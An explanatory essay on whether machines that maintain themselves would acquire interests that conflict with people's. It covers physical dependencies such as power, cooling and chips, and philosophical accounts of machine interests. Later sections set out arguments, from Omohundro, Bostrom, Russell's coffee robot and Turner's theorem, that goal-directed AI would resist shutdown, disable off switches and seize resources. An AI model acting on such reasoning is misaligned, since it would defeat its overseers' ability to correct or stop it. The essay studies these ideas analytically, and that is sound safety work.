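# Would machines that must maintain themselves develop interests that conflict with human interests?

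## What does it mean to say that a machine has needs or interests?

A robot vacuum cleaner needs electricity, and when its battery runs low, it drives back to its dock to recharge. It also needs wheels free of hair and a room that is neither freezing nor very hot. Every machine depends on its surroundings in this way, including the computers that run artificial intelligence (AI). People who study AI disagree about what this dependence could lead to. A capable enough machine might come to guard its power supply much as an animal guards its food, possibly at people's expense. But the comparison with animals may be misleading, because a hungry animal feels something and a vacuum with a flat battery, as far as anyone knows, does not. To follow the dispute, a reader has to distinguish between what a machine needs, what it pursues, and whether anything matters to it.

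A *need* is a condition without which a system stops working. A robot vacuum needs charge in the same sense that a desk lamp needs current, and the lamp has no aims. The system doesn't have to detect the condition or care about it. A typical robot vacuum monitors its battery but not its wheel bearings, and it still stops when the bearings seize.

An agent's *final goal* is what it pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with something else. For the robot vacuum, a clean floor would be the final goal and charging an instrumental one, but both terms are a stretch for a household appliance. An engineer wrote a rule that sends the machine to its dock when its charge is low, and the machine never works out that a flat battery would leave the floor dirty. A more capable system could work that out for itself. Chin (2026) argues in *The Logic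 of Machine Self-Preservation* that a system cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off, so staying on helps even if the system has no wish to live. Such a system has an *instrumental interest* in electricity, meaning a stake that it has only because its goals depend on electricity. Chin's example is a chess computer whose only purpose is to win. It has a reason to stay on during the game but not afterwards, although its hardware still needs as much current as before.

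A *welfare interest* is a stake that a being has because things can go well or badly for it. Philosophers usually tie welfare interests to the capacity to feel. A dog, for example, has a welfare interest in getting water because it suffers without it. A being can have a welfare interest without pursuing any long-term goal, since hunger is bad for a newborn baby even though the baby has no plans. Pursuing a goal is also not enough to give a being a welfare interest. The chess computer may play very well and still not be harmed when the power fails, because it may have no point of view.

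The roboticist Robert Fisher applies much the same test to his own vacuum cleaner. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, he describes its return to the charger as pragmatic rather than panicked, though he also writes that something in its small brain makes it "want to stay alive". The behaviour doesn't show that it wants anything, since a charge threshold and a docking routine would be enough to produce it. For more advanced machines, Fisher separates knowledge from fear. A machine that plans must have some grasp of the future and could infer that one day it will no longer exist, but it would also need feelings to fear that day.

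Three more terms describe what machines do rather than what they have at stake. *Self-maintenance* is whatever a system does to keep its body or hardware working, such as recharging, cooling and repair. *Self-preservation* is behaviour that protects a system's continued operation against threats, including being switched off. The vacuum maintains itself but does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off. *Homeostasis* means keeping internal variables, such as temperature or stored energy, within the range a system can survive. A human body regulates many variables this way, including temperature and blood sugar, while a laptop that speeds up its fan as the processor heats regulates one. Engineers have ordinary reasons to want some of this behaviour. Fisher points out that a robot without protective reflexes would waste money by colliding with things, overheating and never going for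 repairs.

### The body of an AI system

In a household robot, it is easy to identify what has the needs: the chassis, motors and battery. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has no fixed body. It is a very large file of numbers that its operators can copy onto many computers, and they can delete one copy without losing the others. But every run of the model has a physical location, because producing even one sentence requires chips in a particular building, with power and cooling. Two people using the same model at the same moment may be relying on hardware in different countries. The usual word for the material and equipment in which a program (or a mind) runs is its *substrate*.

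Where a machine's body ends is partly a matter of choice. An animal's body ends at its skin, but a model running in a data centre will also stop if a power line fails a hundred kilometres away or, more slowly, if nobody replaces broken parts. We therefore have to count the power lines and the technicians if we are asking what could interrupt the model, but the file and its backups if we are asking what could destroy it for good. Fisher puts a high value on an AI's mind and only a modest one on its body, because the machine could give up its body knowing that a copy of its mind was safe. He suggests that the nearest thing to a fear of death for such a machine might be the worry that nobody had backed it up properly or would ever turn it on again. A backup changes which losses are permanent, but the machine still has physical needs, since a stored copy requires an intact disk and does nothing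 until somebody provides a working computer.

### Butler, Ashby and Grey Walter

Samuel Butler's letter "Darwin Among the Machines", which a Christchurch newspaper printed in June 1863 and *Canterbury Pieces* reprints, treats machines as a new kingdom of life that people are breeding into their own successors. Butler's machines depend on people to feed them, repair them and reproduce them. He reasoned that if mankind disappeared, the machines would be at least as badly off as the British would be if every other animal in the country died, and he concluded that "our interests are inseparable from theirs". He still expected people to become the machines' domestic animals, because every day more of them spent their working lives tending machinery, and he called for the destruction of every machine. The letter therefore describes a conflict over who serves whom in which the machines have needs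 but no desires, and people lose their supremacy through their own service.

In the late 1940s two British researchers built machines that regulated themselves. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed his homeostat in March 1948, according to the University of Illinois Archives. Time's *Science* pages described it as four boxes, each with a magnet swinging above it, and reported Ashby's view that it really thinks. When somebody pushed one of its four moving vanes out of position, all four swung in response, and the machine ran through a table of random electrical settings until it found a combination that brought them to rest (British Library, 2016). Ashby called this capacity ultrastability. The homeostat held its vanes steady, but it did nothing to secure its own electricity. W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, tried to add that ability in two wheeled "tortoises", Elmer and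 Elsie, which he was showing to the press by 1949. Walter's *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953) lists their parts as two receptors (a photocell and a touch switch), two "nerve cells" made from vacuum tubes, and two motors. A tortoise steered towards moderate light and away from strong light. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* (2003) reconstructs how this was supposed to keep it charged. Walter put a bright lamp and a charger in a hutch, and the lamp repelled a tortoise with a full battery. As the battery drained, the amplifiers weakened until the lamp no longer repelled the tortoise, and it drove in. The charger held it there until the battery was full, and then the lamp drove it out again. Holland found no record that the whole cycle ever worked. Walter admitted that most of his creatures, left alone, would run out of energy on the way, and after the lamp set fire to the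 first hutch, nobody fitted a charger to the second.

The tortoise is a useful case because an observer would readily call it hungry. Its steering system did not measure the battery's charge. As the battery ran down, the amplifier weakened and changed how the machine responded to light. In a suitable room with a well-placed lamp, that change would have led it to the charger. A machine can therefore seek what it needs without representing the need or having any goal that the charge would serve. An observer can learn little from its behavior at the charger about what, if anything, is at stake for it.

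### Interests without feeling

Some philosophers think that a machine can have interests even if it feels nothing. John Basl makes the fullest case for this in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, starting with plants. Acid is bad for a maple tree and water is good for it, though the tree presumably cares about neither. Defenders of plant interests distinguish *taking* an interest in something, which requires a mind, from *having* an interest in it. A smoker may have an interest in quitting without caring about it at all.

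Basl works out a tree's interests from the ends its parts serve, to avoid projecting human wishes onto it. The end of a heart is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because natural selection favoured the heart's ancestors for pumping. By the same reasoning, a maple's leaves and roots serve its survival and reproduction, and whatever helps with those ends is in the tree's interest. Basl calls these *teleo interests*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. He contrasts them with psychological interests, which require attitudes, meaning a capacity to like or mind what happens. Consciousness alone would not be enough for psychological interests. A being that saw colours but neither liked nor minded them would lose nothing if someone showed it a red square and then left it in the dark.

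Machines plainly have parts that serve ends. Basl rejects the objection that these ends belong to the people who built the machines. A field of corn exists for human use, yet a drought is bad for the corn even after the farmer has abandoned the field. Human intentions also shaped dogs, but nobody concludes that dogs have no good of their own. He therefore defends the Comparable Welfare Thesis, which holds that if organisms that cannot feel have teleo interests, then so do machines that cannot feel.

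Natural selection shaped organisms to survive and reproduce, so a tree's teleo interests include staying alive. A machine's ends are whatever its designers selected, and these need not include its own survival. A missile, for example, fulfils its purpose by blowing itself up. Even if Basl is right that a vacuum has an interest in charge and clean wheels because it is for cleaning floors, his account does not imply that machines in general have an interest in continuing to exist.

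Basl also thinks that teleo interests give people almost no reason to act. People mostly use machines for their intended purpose, so conflicts are rare, and psychological interests outweigh teleo interests when they occur. He thinks a person who chooses sterilisation does nothing wrong, even though it frustrates the natural function of some organs. He says the same of biologists who grow and then destroy a million trees to learn about the origin of plant life, provided there are no harmful side effects. He therefore concludes that people may recycle their computers "with impunity". He concedes that the tree example will not persuade someone who already thinks the trees matter more than the knowledge. Basl took a firmer position in his 2019 book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*. According to Dunnington's review, the book argues that weeds, corkscrews and computers all have a welfare, but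 that this does not give any of them direct moral status.

On the rival view, only beings that can feel have interests. Basl cites Peter Singer, who thinks it is incoherent to talk about what is good for a plant, and Joel Feinberg, who thinks such talk is really about what is good for sentient beings. On Feinberg's view, acid is bad for a maple because people like maples. This fits ordinary speech poorly, since we say weedkiller is useful to gardeners because it is bad for weeds, though Basl grants that the way people talk proves little. *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines* takes a position in between. It ranks beings in a pyramid, where an entity with a good of its own has at least a minimal moral status and a sentient one has a much higher status. The choice between these views hardly matters for a vacuum cleaner, because none of them gives its owner a serious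 reason to keep it running.

A machine's interests would matter a great deal if it could feel, and Basl's argument is dated on this point. His examples of advanced computers are IBM's Watson and Apple's Siri, and he saw no evidence that such machines were conscious. Even if they were, he added, nobody could tell whether they enjoyed running their programs or hated it, and people have an excuse for neglecting interests they cannot discover. That excuse depends on ignorance, and Basl withdraws it once people have good reason to think they may be creating consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, write that scientists increasingly take seriously the possibility that AI systems might soon be sentient. This is far from evidence that any of them is, but it makes the "yet" in Basl's title more important.

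Whether machines' interests would conflict with people's is therefore two questions. The first is whether a machine would act against people to protect its power, hardware or continued operation. That depends on its goals, abilities and circumstances, and a machine that feels nothing might still do it. The second is whether a machine would have a claim against people, so that cutting off its power could wrong it. That depends on whether anything can go well or badly for the machine. A machine that suffered but never resisted could have such a claim while posing no danger to anyone.

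## What do AI systems physically depend on, and how much of it do people need too?

Most large AI models run in data centres. A mobile robot does some computing on board and may rely on a data centre for the rest. Data centres and robots both need electricity, cooling, spare parts, communication links, protection from damp and dirt, and people to look after them. A human body needs some of the same things, along with several that no machine uses.

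### Electricity

The most widely used figures for data centres' electricity use come from the International Energy Agency (IEA). According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, 17% more than the year before. World electricity demand grew by only 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The agency's central projection is that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand.

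Most of this electricity goes to uses other than AI, such as email, video streaming and online banking. Hannah Ritchie, in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), calculates that the 485 TWh is 1.5% of the roughly 31,800 TWh generated worldwide. She puts AI-focused centres at 155 TWh, or roughly 0.5%. These figures are uncertain. S&P Global estimates that all data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, but it includes cryptocurrency mining, which the IEA leaves out. Ritchie thinks mining explains almost two-thirds of the gap. Neither organisation publishes its method in enough detail to explain the rest.

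The 485 TWh that data centres use in a year averages about 55 gigawatts (GW), out of about 3,600 GW of electricity generated worldwide. A human body runs on roughly 100 watts, from about 2,100 kilocalories of food a day. Data centres therefore use energy as fast as the bodies of 550 million people, and the AI-focused ones as fast as 175 million. All human bodies together use about fifteen times as much as all data centres. But people use much more energy than their bodies need. Ritchie gives the European Union's electricity use, including industry, as 17 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per person per day, which is about 700 watts, or seven times what the body needs.

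The IEA estimates that a traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW) and a large AI centre more than 100 MW, which is about as much power as the bodies of a million people use. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. An AI data centre's load can also swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, so operators are installing large batteries to smooth it.

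### Heat, water and air

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and it fails if that heat is not removed. In a modern data centre, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates that absorb heat from the racks. The coolant then passes the heat to a separate stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

Many sites get rid of the heat by evaporating fresh water. Microsoft says data centres on land consume up to 4.8 litres per kWh. At that maximum rate, a 100 MW site would use about 11.5 million litres a day, roughly what five million people drink. Operators can use far less, because the machines only need somewhere for the heat to go. Kshetri (2026), in *AI’s land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean*, describes a data centre at Sines in Portugal that cools its servers with seawater and returns the water about 1°C warmer.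 People have no substitute for fresh water, and their crops need far more of it than they drink.

Most data centre operators follow temperature guidelines from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Data centres once set their thermostats as low as 13°C, and some kept jackets for visitors. In 2008, according to Energy Star, a US government efficiency programme, ASHRAE widened its recommended range from 20–25°C to 18–27°C. The range applies to the air entering a server, and the chips inside run much hotter. It is partly a commercial agreement, since the major manufacturers accepted these numbers so that warmer rooms would not cause warranty problems, according to TechTarget's *Use ASHRAE guidelines to get server temperature right*. Servers can survive outside the range. TechTarget's *Data center temperature and humidity guidelines* gives an allowable maximum of 32°C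 for one common class of equipment, although few data centres are kept that warm.

The recommended range is close to what people like in an office, but the hard limits differ more. People have to keep their core temperature near 37°C, and in hot air they do this by sweating. Sweat stops cooling the body when the air is saturated, so even a healthy person at rest will eventually overheat at 35°C and 100% humidity. A working chip is hotter than that and can still lose heat to such air, but moisture can condense on circuits and, together with polluted air, corrode them. ASHRAE therefore also limits humidity, and since 2021 its guidelines have taken air pollutants into account, as Uptime Institute's *New ASHRAE guidelines challenge efficiency drive* (2021) explains.

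### Servers under the sea

Microsoft tested servers in conditions that suit machines better than people. In June 2018, its Project Natick team sank a steel capsule the size of a shipping container 36 metres deep off Scotland's Orkney Islands. It held 864 servers in dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure, where a person would lose consciousness almost at once. The capsule drew 240 kilowatts, or about 280 watts per server, nearly three times the power a human body uses. Nobody opened it until the team raised it in July 2020.

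Microsoft's underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* counts six failures among 855 submerged servers and eight among 135 on land, or 0.7% against 5.9%. Microsoft's own total for the capsule is nine servers higher. Fourteen failures is a small number, but only about two would be expected on land if location made no difference, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap.

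The cause is less certain, because the capsule differed from an ordinary data centre in several ways and the Natick project did not test them separately. According to Computing, a British trade publication, the land group ran Microsoft's cloud software in a normal data centre, so it had air, changes in temperature and technicians. In 2020 Microsoft suspected that the main reasons were the nitrogen, which corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and the absence of people bumping into components. Tom's Hardware later reported that the company credited the nitrogen and the steady temperature of the sea.

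Natick showed that servers can run for two years without air or human visits, but the capsule did no repairs, and the team took failed servers offline. Microsoft planned for up to five years without maintenance, after which a crew would raise the capsule and load it with new computers. Lowering and raising the capsule each took a full day, with a barge, winches, robots and unusually calm seas. Microsoft ended the project in 2024 without giving a reason, and Kshetri reports that outside analysts suspect permit requirements and a wish to upgrade equipment faster. In China, a wind-powered underwater data centre in Shanghai began full commercial operation in May 2026. If one computer fails in a sealed module like these, the operator may have to raise the whole module.

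### Which needs do people and machines share?

In *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, Ulrich considers what copies of human minds running on computers would need: electricity, materials for making hardware, links for sending signals, and pressures and temperatures that do not crush or melt a chip. He concludes that the environment restricts biological people far more, which seems right about oxygen and food. But a chip can run badly without melting, so operators keep their servers within a band of nine degrees, and somebody has to replace the chip after some years. Ulrich says little about the industry that would turn the raw materials into new chips.

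The table below sorts the requirements by who needs them. It covers what a body or a machine needs to keep working, so chips are listed as something only machines need, even though modern hospitals and farms use many of them.

| Group | Requirement | Machines | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Energy | Electricity, averaging about 55 GW for all data centres in 2025 | Food, at about 100 W per body; electricity for homes, hospitals and water supply |
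| Shared | Tolerable temperature | 18–27°C recommended for air entering a server | Core temperature near 37°C |
| Shared | Fresh water | Up to 4.8 litres per kWh at some sites, none at others | A few litres a day to drink and far more for crops |
| Shared | Human labour | Construction, repair and the supply of parts | Farming, medicine, care of children |
| Machines only | Replacement chips and memory | New servers about every five years | None |
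| Machines only | Refined minerals for electronics | Inputs to chips, batteries and power equipment | None |
| Machines only | Data links | Cables or radio, depending on the task | None |
| People only | Oxygen | None, and it corrodes parts | A constant supply |
| People only | Food | None | Daily |
| People only | A living biosphere | No direct need | Soil, crops and breathable air |

As long as people replace the servers, mine the copper and run the power stations, AI systems depend indirectly on everything that keeps people alive, including the last group. A server does not need oxygen, for example, but the technician who replaces it does.

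The table also treats data links as one need, although some systems depend on them more than others. A model can keep computing after its building loses its network connection, but it cannot receive requests or send answers. A robot that takes its commands over a wireless network may stop moving if it loses the signal.

### How far are machines from maintaining themselves?

Recharging is the part of self-maintenance that machines do best. Section 1's robot vacuum drives to its dock, and some larger robots, such as the humanoid Walker S2 from the Chinese company UBTech, can swap a flat battery for a charged one. But a robot that swaps its own battery still needs someone else to make the batteries, build the charging station, keep it stocked and connect it to the grid.

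A team at Columbia University has gone further and built robots that replace some of their own parts. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes a bar-shaped module called a Truss Link, which is 28 centimetres long, can extend by about half its length, and has magnets at both ends that grip other links. A single link can only crawl back and forth. In the main experiment, six links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which joined into a larger flat shape and then folded up into a tetrahedron (a pyramid with a triangular base). The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it at least 66% faster down a slope. *Science Advances* published the work in July 2025.

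Another experiment came closer to repair. When a Truss Link's battery runs low, it retracts its magnets and detaches, so the rest of the robot can shed it. The researchers had a tetrahedron attach itself to a fresh link, drop the depleted link it had used as a walking stick, topple over twice to get into position, and pick up the replacement. The robot then moved off again.

A person at a keyboard controlled the links in all the physical experiments, sometimes by starting a prepared sequence of movements. The team needed 37 attempts to work out how to fold the flat shape into a tetrahedron, adjusting the carpet and the obstacles as they went. They first succeeded on the sixth try after the last adjustment. When one robot helped others to form a tetrahedron, the final set-up worked three times in ten. Operator error, low batteries and wireless faults caused many of the failures.

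Wyder and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which the links moved at random. The flat shape appeared in 44% of the runs, partly because the links started close together, but the tetrahedron never formed. They argue that it would form with enough runs, since the physical robots formed it, and that the links could therefore "grow" even if they acted randomly. This inference is weak because a human operator's success after dozens of attempts shows that the shape is possible, but is very little evidence of how often it would arise by chance.

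The team's definition of "metabolism" requires a robot to grow using only its own abilities or help from robots made of the same components, but it allows outsiders to supply the energy and the finished parts. An animal breaks down food and builds new tissue from it, whereas a Truss Link can attach another Truss Link but cannot make a motor or a magnet. People pay more than $200 for the materials in each link. The link also lacks a built-in charging circuit, which the team suggests adding. The researchers still see this as a step towards independence. Wyder told Columbia Engineering that true autonomy requires robots to "physically sustain themselves", and his team doubts that human engineers will be able to maintain the growing number of robots in the long run.

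Replacing a chip is much harder than replacing a magnetic rod. Miners have to extract the raw materials, refiners purify them, and factories etch circuits too small to see before other workers assemble, test and ship the chips. Even the whole human economy can't currently make enough of some parts. The IEA expects a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use to last until at least the end of 2027. Supplies of transformers and power electronics are also strained, and some of this equipment depends on critical inputs from a few producers, notably in China. No robot or AI system today could run this supply chain without people, so a machine that could repair every fault in its own building would still run out of parts if people stopped supplying them.

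Data centres also still need workers on site. Microsoft's William Chappell said in 2020 that one of the company's dreams was to make data centres reliable enough to do without them. Four years later Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's cloud operations, told an interviewer that the company was looking at robots mainly because some new servers would be very heavy. A full AI rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck. Walsh added that Microsoft was well aware it needed people.

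### Who is fighting over data centres today?

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity but a large share in a few places. They use about 5% of the electricity in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and more than a quarter in Virginia, according to Our World in Data. Residents there worry about their bills, their water and the strain on the grid. In a Gallup poll from March 2026 that Kshetri cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their communities. *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026) describes a study in which the International Data Center Authority, a think tank, warned that fast growth could lead countries such as the United States to put up new barriers.

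The IEA argues that a new data centre can raise electricity prices where supply is already tight, because someone has to pay for new power stations and lines. Where a region has spare capacity, steady extra demand can lower prices by spreading fixed costs over more customers. Policymakers ultimately decide who pays for upgrades.

The parties to these disputes are all people or organisations that people run. A technology company wants to sell computing, a utility wants to recover its costs, and a household wants a bill it can afford. These motives explain the disputes without assuming that an AI model wants electricity, and an aluminium smelter that used as much power would cause much the same argument. The disputes are good evidence that grid capacity is scarce enough for people to compete over, but they aren't evidence of whether a machine has a stake in the outcome. An AI system could have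 a stake if an operator gave it the job of keeping a site supplied with power, because its goal would then depend on winning the dispute.

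## Why would a machine with a goal care about its power supply, hardware and surroundings?

A system that manages a data centre's power supply has an obvious stake in electricity, but machines that play chess or carry parcels have goals that don't involve it. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known argument that such machines would guard their power supply too, in *The basic AI drives* (2008). The philosopher Nick Bostrom restated it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), and other researchers have since proved versions of it for simplified agents.

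### From playing chess to guarding the power supply

In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. The definition applies whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. His example is a robot that plays chess.

Omohundro begins with self-improvement. If the robot can change its own software, a better search method will help it in every later game. But a careless change could alter its goal, so the robot has reason to work out exactly what that goal is first. He thinks it would end up with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. The robot would then choose the action with the highest *expected utility*, the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. An agent whose preferences don't fit this pattern can waste its resources. For example,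 someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever and end up no better off.

The robot would also protect its goal. If someone changed the goal to include checkers, the robot would play less chess, which is a loss according to its present goal.

The next step is self-protection. Like Chin's chess computer, the robot has a reason to stay on, and so to stop people from unplugging it. It only has to value future games, understand that it can't play them while it is off, and have some way to avoid being turned off. This step requires much less than the earlier ones, because the robot doesn't have to improve itself or have perfectly consistent preferences. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this argument and explains it to his friends.

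A blown fuse would stop the robot playing chess just as an engineer switching it off would, so a robot with a reason to stop the engineer also has a reason to fit a backup battery. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, applies the same reasoning to physical damage and the loss of resources. He expects such systems to toughen their hardware and to keep several copies of their data in different places, because a fire or flood usually strikes only one. A system that controlled its own data centre would have similar reasons to order spare parts before the old ones failed, keep the cooling running through a heatwave and avoid building on a flood plain.

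Omohundro's last main step is to argue that a machine can pursue almost any goal better with more resources, namely space, time, free energy and matter. The chess robot could use more computing power to search more moves, and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. This goes well beyond self-maintenance, because the robot needs only a certain amount of electricity to keep running but can use any amount to play better chess. Since its goal includes nothing about who owns the electricity or the money, Omohundro predicts that it would break into computers and rob banks.

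He also expects such a system to use its resources efficiently, moving them between its parts until an extra unit would help its goal equally in each. The robot would therefore use power for upkeep, such as running its cooling fans, only until another watt would help its goal more in the processor.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He doesn't think harm is inevitable, because designers could give a machine a goal that also counts the harm it does to people, and he urges them to do so.

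### Bostrom's version and Russell's coffee robot

Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading, since it suggests an urge that someone might resist through willpower. Most adults have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

His own argument starts from what he calls the *orthogonality thesis*, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on an island. So we can't predict a machine's final goal from its intelligence, but we may be able to predict some of its instrumental goals, because certain things help across a wide range of final goals and situations, a thesis known as *instrumental convergence*.

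Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because if it still exists later, it will often be able to act then to make success more likely. He grants that a designer could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, but even that agent would usually have some instrumental reason to survive.

To keep operating, a machine needs a working processor, electricity and a temperature its hardware can tolerate. How long it has reason to secure these things depends on how far ahead its goal extends. A three-hour task gives it reason to secure only three hours of charge, while a twenty-year task gives it reason to secure several generations of replacement chips, which today means keeping chip factories open and the people who run them employed.

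Bostrom argues that even a modest goal can lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. An agent that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources after it had made them, in order to keep checking the count. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and lost nothing that mattered to it. He adds that gathering more may not be worth the effort if the agent lacks the technology to do it easily or to turn raw materials into something useful, or if rivals of similar power have already taken what there is.

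The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the argument famous with a robot that fetches coffee. Russell (2017) wrote in a set of slides that death isn't bad in itself; "it's just hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead". In later slides, he concludes that the robot must disable its off switch. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes his mathematical version, in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the person would switch the robot off. Russell stresses that the robot has no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

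Russell calls this a simple mathematical observation, and it is correct for the case he describes, but there the robot values only coffee and loses nothing by pressing the button. If reaching the button took so long that the robot would probably fetch less coffee, it would leave the person alone. Likewise, a coffee robot would always accept a backup battery that had no drawbacks, but it might turn down one so heavy that it slowed every trip.

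Russell's robot is also certain that fetching coffee is the right thing to do. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) analyses a game in which a person can press a robot's off switch and the robot can disable it. A robot that is certain of its goal has an incentive to disable the switch unless the person is perfectly rational, but a robot that is unsure what its goal should be, and treats the person's decision as evidence, can have a reason to leave the switch working.

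Suppose the robot thinks a trip is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 6 units of harm. Going ahead regardless is worth 2 units on average. If a person knows which it is and will switch the robot off in the harmful case, letting the person decide raises the average to 5 units, because the robot does 10 units of good half the time and nothing the other half. But the robot still has a reason to keep its battery charged, because a flat battery would stop the good trips as well as the harmful ones. Unlike a person's decision to switch the robot off, a power cut isn't evidence about whether the trip was a good idea. Uncertainty about its goal can therefore remove a machine's reason to resist people without removing its reason to maintain itself.

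### When does maintenance pay?

Omohundro and Bostrom show why a machine might have some reason to look after itself, but not how strong that reason is. Suppose a delivery robot's only goal is to make as many deliveries as possible. Each day, it can either work the whole day and make 10 deliveries, with a 5% chance of breaking down for good, or set aside time for maintenance and make 9, with a 1% chance of breaking down for good. Any breakdown happens at the end of the day, after that day's deliveries.

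Without maintenance, the expected number of deliveries is 10 on the first day. The robot has a 95% chance of still working on the second day, so the expected number falls to 9.5 that day and about 9 on the third, for a total of about 28.5. With maintenance the three-day total is about 26.7, so the robot makes more deliveries over three days if it skips maintenance. Over an unlimited period, a robot that skips maintenance lasts 20 days and makes 200 deliveries on average, while a maintained one lasts 100 days and makes 900.

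| Length of the job | Expected deliveries without maintenance | Expected deliveries with maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 28.5 | 26.7 |
| 6 days | 53.0 | 52.7 |
| 7 days | 60.3 | 61.1 |
| 30 days | 157.1 | 234.3 |
| Unlimited | 200 | 900 |

Maintenance becomes worthwhile once the job lasts seven days. The robot's hardware and what it needs to keep working are the same in every row, and only the length of the job changes.

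A robot that could decide each morning whether to maintain itself would do better still. Maintenance today means one fewer delivery and lowers the chance of a breakdown by four percentage points. This is worthwhile only if the robot expects to make more than 25 deliveries after today, since 4% of 25 is one. With four days of work left, counting today, it expects about 28.5 after today, so it maintains itself, but with three days left it expects 19.5, so it stops. On a seven-day job this policy yields about 62.9 deliveries, more than either fixed policy. A goal-directed machine might therefore maintain itself for years and then neglect maintenance for its last three days of work.

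The time upkeep takes matters too. With no time limit on the goal, maintenance would increase total deliveries even if it left the robot time for only three a day, because 100 days at that rate gives 300 deliveries, compared with 200 without maintenance. Over 30 days, the robot would have to make at least seven a day for maintenance to be worthwhile. The same calculation applies to hours spent charging or a detour to avoid a flooded street. An instrumental interest in any of these things can be strong, weak or absent, depending on how long the goal runs and how much of that time the upkeep takes.

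### What if another machine can take over?

So far, a breakdown has ended the deliveries. If instead a spare robot took over at once and at no cost whenever one broke down, and there were always more spares, neglected robots would make 10 deliveries every day and maintained ones would make 9. The first robot's goal would then give it a reason not to maintain itself.

In practice, replacing a robot costs something. Over 100 days of work, maintenance prevents about four breakdowns but means 100 fewer deliveries, so it breaks even if a replacement costs as much as 25 deliveries are worth. The robot should maintain itself if a replacement costs more than that, and otherwise should work until it wears out.

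All this assumes that the robot's goal is for parcels to arrive, whoever brings them. If its designers had told it to make as many deliveries as possible *itself*, a spare would not help, and the robot would still have the same reason to maintain itself. Even a robot that can rely on spares has a reason to keep them available, with charged batteries and a working depot.

Omohundro accepts that losing one copy of a system matters less when many copies are running. He still expects each copy to protect itself in most cases, because it will be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. The delivery robot therefore has a reason to be cautious about relying on a spare from an unknown manufacturer, but the reason is weak if the two robots are identical and the delivery robot knows it.

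A machine sometimes has a reason to let another machine with the same goal replace it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes two AI systems with the same goal, the weaker of which might conclude that it should destroy itself so that the stronger one can take charge. Similarly, a slow delivery robot using the only charger might have reason to give it up if a faster one were waiting.

Bostrom draws a similar conclusion about software. A program that can move between bodies or make exact copies of itself may have little reason to preserve any particular physical object. He suggests that, for such an agent, survival would largely mean that its goals continue. An AI system working on a long task in a data centre might therefore have no reason to defend its server, as long as another was free. It would have more reason to protect its backups and the electricity for at least one server.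 It would also have reason to object if its operators replaced it with a system with a different goal, even on the same hardware.

### Would most goals favour staying on?

The delivery robot has a known goal. To predict how a machine with an unknown goal would behave, we would have to know how many of its possible goals give it a reason to stay in operation. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about this in 2021.

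For example, an agent might have to choose between being off for good and staying on, which would let it pick any one of three other outcomes. If its preferences are random, with no ties, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite. There is then a three in four chance that it has to stay on to get its favourite. If staying on led to nine outcomes instead of three, the chance would be nine in ten.

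Being on matters to the agent only because it keeps more outcomes open. The same reasoning applies to charging a battery. A robot might be stuck in one place if its battery runs flat, but able to choose among three others if it charges. If its preferences about where to end up were picked at random, it would usually do better by charging.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version. Roughly, if every outcome an agent could reach after one choice has a counterpart among those it could reach after another, and the second choice also offers extra outcomes, then the second choice is at least as good for most ways of assigning rewards. In the small case, being off corresponds to A, and B and C are the extra outcomes.

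The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of possible states. In the summary by Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the agent follows an endless path through them.
- The agent gets a reward for each state it visits and maximises the total, with later rewards counting for less.
- It chooses perfectly, so it makes no mistakes about what its actions will lead to.
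- The options have the matching structure described above, which not every environment has.
- "Most" means most of the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, so that no state is more likely than another to carry a high reward.

An agent that cares little about later rewards may also settle for being off if A, B and C take longer to reach, even when it prefers one of them. The delivery robot neglected itself on short jobs for a similar reason.

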